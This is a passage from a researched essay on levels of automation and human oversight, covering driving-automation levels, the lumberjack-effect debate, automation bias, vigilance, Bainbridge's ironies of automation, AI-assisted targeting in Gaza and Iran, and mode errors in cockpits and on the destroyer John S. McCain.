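Levels of autonomy have continued to spread despite these objections. In 2025 researchers proposed levels for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The best-known levels are probably those for cars. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), and the US road-safety regulator has adopted them.

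*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) examines Level 2, at which the car steers and controls its own speed. The driver has to supervise the car, intervene when necessary, judge when to switch the automation on or off, and take over all the driving immediately if required. Canellas and Haga compare this to a team of two in which only one person has the instructions. The other has to be ready to finish the job without warning, and takes all the blame if it goes wrong.

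The standard describes itself as a classification that "imposes no requirements", but in practice a car's level has legal weight. Canellas and Haga reported that Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. They also note that "levels are assigned, rather than measured", and that a level reflects the manufacturer's design intent. A carmaker could therefore influence how much regulation its car faced by how it described the driver's job, whether or not drivers could do that job.

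The driving levels also leave out much of what matters for safety. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the 2016 version excluded automatic emergency braking, so a car's ability to stop itself before a collision did not raise its level. Kaber defends levels in general but says that the driving levels do not address safety. Sheridan, quoted by Canellas and Haga, cited them as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

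Canellas and Haga go further and describe deaths in automated cars as a symptom of the levels. All five fatal Tesla crashes they counted involved Level 2 automation. But most of their evidence is about how hard it is to watch a machine for long periods and then take over at once, which would be just as hard if the car had not been assigned a level. The label adds to the danger in a more limited way, by presenting whatever the car cannot do as a complete job that a driver can be expected to perform.

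## Does more automation leave people worse at handling its failures?

The best-known prediction about levels of automation is the **lumberjack effect**, which holds that more automation improves people's performance more while it works and harms it more when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but worse at coping when it makes a mistake.

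If the lumberjack effect holds, a missile battery crew used to a lot of help from software will struggle more when the software fails than a crew used to less help. Bainbridge had already argued that automation can leave people with harder work and less practice at it, and the lumberjack effect is a testable version of part of that argument.

Even a strong lumberjack effect would not always be a reason to automate less. Suppose a crew with a highly automated system makes the right decision 95 per cent of the time when the system works and 40 per cent when it fails, while a crew with a simpler system makes the right decision 90 and 70 per cent of the time. If each system fails once in 100 decisions, the highly automated crew is right about 94 per cent of the time overall, compared with 90 per cent for the other crew. But if a wrong decision during a failure does 20 times as much harm as one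 made while the system works, the simpler system leads to less harm. Designers therefore need to know how large the effect is, as well as whether it exists.

### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, an engineering psychologist in Berlin, and three colleagues, including Wickens, combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two **degrees of automation**. A degree combines the stages and levels of the model that Wickens helped develop in 2000. A system has a higher degree if it automates a stage more fully, automates a later stage, or automates more stages. Software that recommends a target therefore has a higher degree than software that only labels what the radar has found.

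Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems once by degree of automation and once by the results people achieved, counting two results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It runs from +1 (every step up in automation brought a higher result) to −1 (every step up brought a lower one).

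| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation, people tended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Do better |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Do worse |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Feel less loaded |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Know less about what was happening |

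The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. Only nine experiments tested what happened after a breakdown, and five of those found that people did worse with more automation. Because the scores come from rankings, a designer cannot use them to judge how far performance fell.

The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this shift, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to rest on two experiments. Onnasch's team suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, which helps them when the automation stops. The team advised designers who worry about recovery to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

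A flight experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) fits that advice. When a computer found and identified the target but pilots kept control of weapon release, they responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation.

This boundary differs from the one between "in the loop" and "on the loop". A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode is in the loop, but the computer has already made part of the decision. If Onnasch's team is right, requiring the operator's approval may not preserve the awareness that comes from working out what to do.

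### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, airline pilots did better in routine work with more automation, one group of military staff did worse, and air traffic controllers and a second military group showed no difference. Only the experiment with controllers tested how well people worked by hand after the automation failed, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on how well they did.

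Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed four older nuclear control room simulator studies in the slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In one, from 1998, they tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from records of which automatic devices had run and for how long. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula. In another, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop and flagged 17 probable cases, but concluded after an expert review of these cases that the expected decline in performance was absent.

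The other two studies, both from 2002, tested software that helps operators work through a procedure. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on workload, situation awareness or how well participants handled failures. This evidence is limited because most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the software.

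The last study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), became the centre of the dispute. Licensed crews used the procedure software at four degrees of automation in a full simulator. Each crew tested the plant's pressure-relief valves, and one valve stuck open. Later faults made the stuck valve dangerous, and the crew had to shut a second valve to stop the plant losing coolant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither workload nor the crews' handling of the failure changed measurably.

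### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and his co-authors replied that the support software kept working when the valve failed. Software that helps people manage faults may well help them more as its degree of automation rises, so good performance with a stuck valve would not contradict the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's own 2018 table gives this reply some support, because they entered the experiment's performance result under routine work and left the column for failures blank.

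However, the stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure, because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. So the operators lost the software's help even though the software itself had not failed.

Wickens and colleagues had four further objections:

- **No routine measure.** The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews were trading one kind of performance for another. This is correct, although the other 2002 study did measure it.
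- **Situation awareness.** Operators rated how important various plant readings had been after the scenario ended. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The objection is sound, but the 2014 meta-analysis was not strict either, since it counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness.
- **Sample size.** Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect, and still found none on response time or task performance.
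- **The operators' own ratings.** Crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because measured performance did not change, and unfamiliar software could also explain it.

Another weakness is that every scenario included a stuck valve. After the first one, crews had reason to expect another, whereas a real failure may come after years of reliable service.

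The evidence for the lumberjack effect is therefore reasonable for novices on simple tasks but thin for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that designers cannot assume a higher degree of automation will make an expert crew worse at recovery, but not that expert crews are immune. Wickens and his co-authors themselves call the question open for real workplaces. Accident reports often mention lost situation awareness, but they cannot answer the question because nobody counts the flights on which crews of highly automated aircraft noticed a failure and dealt with it.

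### What counts as an automation failure?

Skraaning and Jamieson addressed the problem of the stuck valve in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that some definitions of automation failure are too narrow to cover real accidents and others too broad to explain anything, and they proposed a taxonomy. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues summarise it in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024) as three kinds of failure that automation causes, plus a separate category for human and organisational slips.

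| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | One part of the automation fails | An autopilot loses power |
| Systemic | Equipment, software or functions interact badly | A faulty sensor triggers an automatic manoeuvre |
| Interaction breakdown | The automation's design does not suit the people using it | A system changes mode without making this obvious |
| Human or organisational slip | People misuse or misunderstand the automation | An untrained operator switches it off by accident |

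Van Paassen and his co-authors sort failures by how they arise, and add a class for automation that works as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee. For example, when a Boeing 737 MAX lost a door plug in flight, a device automatically opened the cockpit door because cabin pressure fell, and the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. The researchers also point out that engineers may not count a broken sensor as part of the automation, but operators who lose the automation's help will see an automation failure. By that standard, the stuck valve in the nuclear study was a fair test of automation failure.

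The kind of failure could change the size of the lumberjack effect. A crew whose screen goes blank knows at once that it has to work by hand. If the software carries on with bad data, the crew first has to notice the problem, which may take longer if it has left more to the software. Researchers have rarely tested this. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving for the special issue on the 2024 article and found only two that used a systemic failure.

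The 15 commentaries in that issue did not end the dispute. Many contributors agreed that experiments should use more realistic failures, but they disagreed about how much the definition should cover. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to study how a whole system of several people and machines responds, which is close to the joint view of Hollnagel and Woods. Skraaning and Jamieson were wary of going that far, because a definition that includes every bad outcome is hard to test. Similarly, they found Dekker and Woods's accounts of accidents vivid but difficult to turn into experiments.

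### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

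Suppose software labels 90 of 100 aircraft correctly and an operator alone would get 80 right. When the operator uses the software, they overrule it 12 times, correcting four of its errors but replacing eight correct labels with wrong ones. Together they get 86 right, which is better than the operator alone but worse than the software alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new review covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

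| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The figures are again in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means the better solo performer would beat the combination about 60 per cent of the time.

The 2026 comparison with the better performer uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It is also slightly biased against the human-AI combination, because picking the higher of two solo scores favours whichever was lucky. Results varied widely between experiments, and only 30 papers were checked by hand at each step of the automated process. Still, two largely separate sets of studies had similar findings, which gives reason to doubt that adding a person to a capable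 system always improves its decisions.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is slight evidence against Dekker and Woods, who doubt that designers can get far by asking "who does what". But Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

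These averages include both an AI's right answers and its wrong ones, so they are weak evidence of how people handle its failures. Research on automation bias addresses that question more directly.

### Automation bias in target identification

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alarm, without checking other evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, such as firing at an airliner because the software labelled it hostile, and errors of omission, such as ignoring an incoming missile because no alarm sounded.

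Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which people fail to consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. An operator who never opens the flight plan shows weak bias, while one who reads it and still accepts the "hostile" label shows strong bias. Showing the flight plan beside the label might help the first operator but would do little for the second. Both forms differ from approval fatigue, in which a stream of requests wears down the person approving them.

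For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a military scenario. Participants first identified a target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers could then see who switched to a wrong answer on a machine's advice and who rejected correct advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

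*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm. The researchers think military education and training with AI may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it.

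There are other possible explanations. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and they took the survey in May 2025, at least about two years after the public did, when AI was more familiar to everyone. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not reproduce a long shift in which the software is right every time. As with the nuclear crews, the result gives us reason not to assume that trained people behave like the general public, but it is not enough to conclude that training solves the problem.

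People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training operators only to doubt their software could make such mistakes more likely.

Better software does not remove automation bias either. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This resembles the lumberjack effect, with reliability in place of the degree of automation. An air-defence crew may be least likely to question a wrong label when the software has almost always been right.

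## What work does automation leave to weapon operators?

When software identifies aircraft, the operator still has to monitor the software and take over if it fails. The psychologist Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people monitor automation poorly and that automation deprives them of the practice they need to take over. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, but weapon crews face the same problems and often have less time to deal with them.

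### The tasks that designers cannot automate

Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. Designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate, so the operator's new job may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them.

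Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, made much the same point to Breaking Defense. When designers do not know how to do something, he said, "we just hand the control back to the human being", even if that person may have no chance of success.

Identification software in an air-defence battery, for example, can easily label an airliner that is on its planned route and answering electronic queries. It leaves the operator the aircraft that is off its route, has a broken transponder and keeps fading from the radar. Such aircraft were always the hardest to identify, but an operator who identified everything by hand also saw hundreds of ordinary flights and learned what normal traffic looked like. Bainbridge warned that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts.

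### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, traces the systematic study of vigilance to this problem.

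Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a simple substitute for a radar screen that Mackworth built. A pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally skipped a step. In sessions of up to two hours, participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. A half-hour break restored it.

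Warning participants to expect more skips at a certain point made no difference. A telephone message urging them to try harder sharply improved their performance, but *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the benefit to the interruption rather than the encouragement. Feedback on performance also helped.

Bainbridge, relying on Mackworth, wrote that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Many later experiments confirmed that performance declines over time, but her limit is too strict. In some studies, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another, people who had practised until the task became automatic performed steadily.

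Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop looking for a while. The 2025 review concludes that no single explanation will cover every case. The best remedy for an armed force depends on the cause. Breaks should help operators who have stopped looking, but may do less for those who demand more evidence because they have learned that real signals are rare. An analysis of 30 studies supported this last explanation, finding that people start by expecting too many signals and then report fewer to match the true rate. An operator who has made that adjustment may notice that a label looks odd but not report it.

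Mackworth's participants had 36 signals an hour, while an air-defence crew may go weeks without a single wrong label. Michael Vane, a US Army major general, described the problem of vigilance in air defence as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". The experiments show that people detect fewer signals when signals are rarer, but they cannot show how many errors a real crew would miss, because no laboratory reproduces months of such boredom.

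An alarm can take over some of the watching, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Her other objection to monitoring applies even to someone who never gets tired. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The person watching it therefore cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

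### Two chances a year to learn

Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls and skill at diagnosis. Bainbridge observed that an experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Diagnostic skill fades too, because it depends on knowledge that people build by acting and seeing the results, and that they recall most easily when they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

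Suppose a battery's software misclassifies one track in 10,000 and its crew sees 50 tracks a day. An error then occurs about every 200 days, so a crew on a one-year tour gets roughly two chances to learn from one. If errors occur at random, about one crew in six will go the year without any. The others will learn from an error only if somebody discovers that the label was wrong. A crew identifying tracks by hand would make more than 18,000 identifications in the same year.

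By the time the crew has to take over, something has usually gone wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be out of practice and overloaded. This may partly explain the lumberjack effect.

The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Plant operators who controlled the process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An air-defence operator who looks up at an alarm may have only seconds, and may not know that a friendly aircraft reported a broken transponder an hour earlier.

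Bainbridge's short paper gives more argument than evidence on skill decay. She cites studies that compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but none that followed the same people as they moved from manual work to monitoring. Her reasoning is plausible, but an army could not use it to predict how quickly a crew's skills will fade or how much practice the crew would need to keep them.

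### Why "unmanned" aircraft need so many people

Removing the pilot from an aircraft does not necessarily reduce the number of people it needs. The Defense Science Board reported in 2012 that the extra data from the Predator, an American drone that crews fly from the ground, had required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol, which keeps drone coverage over an area.

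This was partly because commanders asked for more than the original plan, which was for drones to fly about 20 patrols, mainly to find and observe targets. Demand grew to 85 patrols around the clock, which would need 14,450 people at 170 per patrol.

Much of the work left to drone crews is also work that people do badly. Two soldiers often operated a small drone, one flying it and the other watching raw video, possibly for hours. The Board thought that existing software could detect objects of interest and alert an operator, so that one part-time operator in charge of several drones could replace both soldiers. But such software can flag only the objects that its designers have modelled. Only the operator could spot anything else, and they would have less reason to watch the video.

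These figures do not show that automation itself increased the need for staff. The Board does not compare the Predator with crewed aircraft flying the same number of patrols. Some of the Predator's costs also came from too little automation, as the Board estimated that automating take-off and landing could save the armed forces 30 per cent of its operating costs. But the Predator does show that an armed force estimating its staffing needs has to count the people who watch, sort and pass on what the aircraft collects, as well as anyone on board. It also has to expect commanders to want more of this material.

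### Twenty seconds to approve a target

When software proposes targets, people are left to approve them. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on the Israeli military's use of Lavender in Gaza. The software flags people as suspected militants. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one of his sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. The source said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp".

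According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the same investigation, the list reached 37,000 people at one point, and Israeli intelligence knew that the system was only 90 per cent accurate in identifying militants. All the sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that a target is male would catch few of these mistakes, because any man the software wrongly flagged would pass.

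Common Dreams quotes another source, who said that officers at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but at some point came to rely on it and checked only the target's sex. Research on vigilance and automation bias would predict this drift. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets probably also contributed. If so, warning officers about automation bias would not be enough while their commanders still wanted the same number of targets.

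An Israeli intelligence source, in a report cited by The Conversation, said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That depends on how many people review targets and how fast commanders want them. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in about 23 eight-hour days. An army that wanted half-hour reviews could have staffed them, though even half an hour may be too short to establish who somebody is.

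The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account of their work. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers may attack. Under their rules, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike after a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. The IDF also say that such tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

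The IDF's statement sets out rules, while the anonymous sources describe what they did in practice, so both accounts could be partly true. The statement gives no figures for how long analysts spent on each suggestion or how many they rejected, though such figures would help settle the matter.

The United States used AI to select targets on a similar scale in its war with Iran. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Maven Smart System drew on hundreds of intelligence sources to recommend targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. The speed also benefited American aircrews, who received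 warnings of Iranian threats in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

The rate of a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how much time was available to review each one, because many people could work at once and planners may have studied some targets long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), called the time for review "exceedingly small" but gave no figure. There is therefore less evidence on review times for Iran than for Gaza.

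On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record of it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI to do work that had once taken analysts hours.

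David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said he believed a person had made the final decision (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026). If he is right, a human was in the loop and approved the strike without catching the outdated record. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure was due to the software. People made similar mistakes with old intelligence before they had AI.

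Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may prevent some mistakes, because software is well suited to searching thousands of records for old images. But as with Bainbridge's alarm, somebody has to notice when the verification software fails, for example because it relies on the same outdated record as the targeting software.

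### Can training or better automation solve the problem?

Training can replace some of the practice that automation takes away. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator. A battery crew that had one simulator session a week, with one wrong label in each, would get 52 chances a year to catch an error instead of two. Vigilance experiments give some support to such training, because people who first trained with frequent signals later did better than others even when signals were rare.

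Simulator training can include only the faults that trainers know about or can imagine. Bainbridge therefore wanted simulators to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. Written procedures have the same limit, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* extends the point to design and automation, which engineers use, along with training and procedures, to control the variability of human performance. Few of these remedies would work if people did not also vary what they do to suit the situation.

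Good training also reduces the savings that make automation attractive. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most investment in training. Hawley reached a similar conclusion from his work on Patriot.

Crews can also learn from real operations if somebody finds out what happened. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answer afterwards. Checking the results of strikes would give the people who approve targets feedback they otherwise lack.

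Better automation raises a harder question. Suppose engineers make the battery's software ten times more accurate, but the crew, which used to catch half of its errors, now sees so few that it catches none.

| | One error in 10,000 tracks | One error in 100,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between errors | 200 days | 2,000 days |
| Chance that a crew sees no errors in a year | 16% | 83% |
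| Share of errors the crew catches | Half | None |
| Errors that get past the crew each year | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the better software lets through only a fifth as many errors, so Bainbridge's ironies are no reason to reject more accurate automation. They do give reason to doubt an armed force that cites the accuracy of its software and then counts the crew as a second safeguard, as if the crew would still catch half of the remaining errors.

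The example also assumes that the software is more accurate in the field, which buyers have to test. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. She argued that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the system. Where there is more time, she proposed that the computer work by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. A missile defence system that worked at this pace would fire too late to stop a ballistic missile. But a headquarters drawing up a list of targets can usually wait, and could limit the list to the number that its analysts have time to examine.

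## Why do crews lose track of what their automation is doing?

Operators can be alert, well practised and busy at the controls and still be wrong about what their machine is doing. Often they have lost track of its **mode**, a setting that determines how the machine responds to a given input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots set the descent on a display that shows vertical speed in feet per minute in one mode and an angle in degrees in the other. An entry for 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as one for 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, the aircraft descends about four times as fast at 2,500 feet per minute as it does at 2.5 degrees.

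A mode error is a failure of the joint human-machine system. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

### How a mode change becomes a surprise

Early automatic systems had few modes and changed mode only when an operator told them to. Later ones also change mode by themselves, for example when an aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or its speed drifts out of a safe range. Designers add modes to suit different customers and conditions. In the cockpit that Sarter and Woods studied, pilots had at least five ways to change altitude, and had to know how each one worked and which was active.

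An **automation surprise** is an event in which automation does something its operators neither expected nor can readily explain. Sarter and Woods use the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 as an example:

1. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had set earlier. At that point, the selection also switched the automation to "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending.
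2. The new mode appeared as a label on the instrument panel. The pilot was not expecting a change, so he may not have looked.
3. The crew apparently continued the approach as if the old mode were still active.
4. They discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

The pilot's knowledge is inferred from his actions, but the sequence is typical. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for instance when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to respond. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback.

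Mode changes cluster in climbs and descents, when pilots are busiest. The aviation psychologist Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for technology that saves work in quiet periods and adds it in busy ones.

### What pilots missed in the cockpit studies

Sarter and Woods studied how pilots used the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. They first surveyed pilots at one airline, and 135 of its 887 pilots on that aircraft replied. Two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent said it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter then watched ten crews training to fly the aircraft. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, but even late in training they had trouble with unusual situations.

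In an experiment based on these problems, 20 pilots, 14 of them experienced on the aircraft, each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse on tasks that depended on knowing what a mode would do.

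| Task | What the 20 pilots knew or missed |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which would push the power back up |
| Predict the mode labels during take-off | 5 named both relevant labels; 3 could name neither |
| Leave approach mode during the final descent | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |
| State when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |

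The researchers also switched off the simulated radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display where the beam's indicator had disappeared.

Pilots also commonly made the mistake of entering a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode that would achieve it. This happened 11 times, nine of them with the six pilots who were new to the aircraft. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots treated the automation like a human colleague, who would understand that a new target is an instruction to go there.

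The studies are good evidence that competent pilots had gaps in their knowledge that routine flying did not expose, but weaker evidence that these gaps were dangerous. Pilots who had been surprised by the automation may have been more likely to answer the survey, and several of the simulator failures were wrong answers to questions rather than wrong actions. Sarter and Woods also had no comparison group flying a cockpit with fewer modes.

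*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports a later survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, which estimated that each pilot had about three automation surprises a year. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. At those rates, each pilot would have an incident worth reporting about once every three years.

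### Observability and directability

When pilots described these incidents, they asked "What is it doing now?", "What will it do next?" and "How did I get into this mode?" These questions are about **observability**, which is how easily people can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Pilots also asked "How do I stop this machine from doing this?", which is about **directability**, or how easily people can change what the automation does while events unfold.

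A crew can see what its automation is doing and still be unable to redirect it without turning it off. In one incident from Sarter and Woods's survey, air traffic control told a crew on its final descent to stop descending and turn left. The pilots knew that approach mode was on. They tried to replace it with two other modes, but neither would engage, and they finally turned all the automation off.

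An air-defence battery can have the opposite problem. A button that halts an engagement makes the battery directable, at least when there is time to press it. But if the screen shows the label "hostile" without the reasons, the operator has little basis for deciding whether to press it. Bradshaw and colleagues use Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for capable machines that do not give people the signals they need to predict and control them.

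A drone's route planner could reach level 6 without explaining its choices or letting the crew change them quickly, because levels of automation don't measure either ability.

### A destroyer, a drone and a targeting device

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Its crew steered and controlled the engines from touch screens, and could move either function from one console to another. This was useful, but Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reports that a transfer could happen by accident.

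While the crew were moving control of the engines, control of the steering also moved, from the helmsman's console to a neighbouring one, the lee helm. The helmsman thought the ship had lost its steering, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, steering was available throughout. The crew had also set the port and starboard throttles differently, which pushed the ship off course, and another steering station briefly applied port rudder. The destroyer turned into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

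The steering system was in a backup manual mode. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* explains that this mode let one console take over the steering unilaterally. The agency found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely and that the ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control (findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker).

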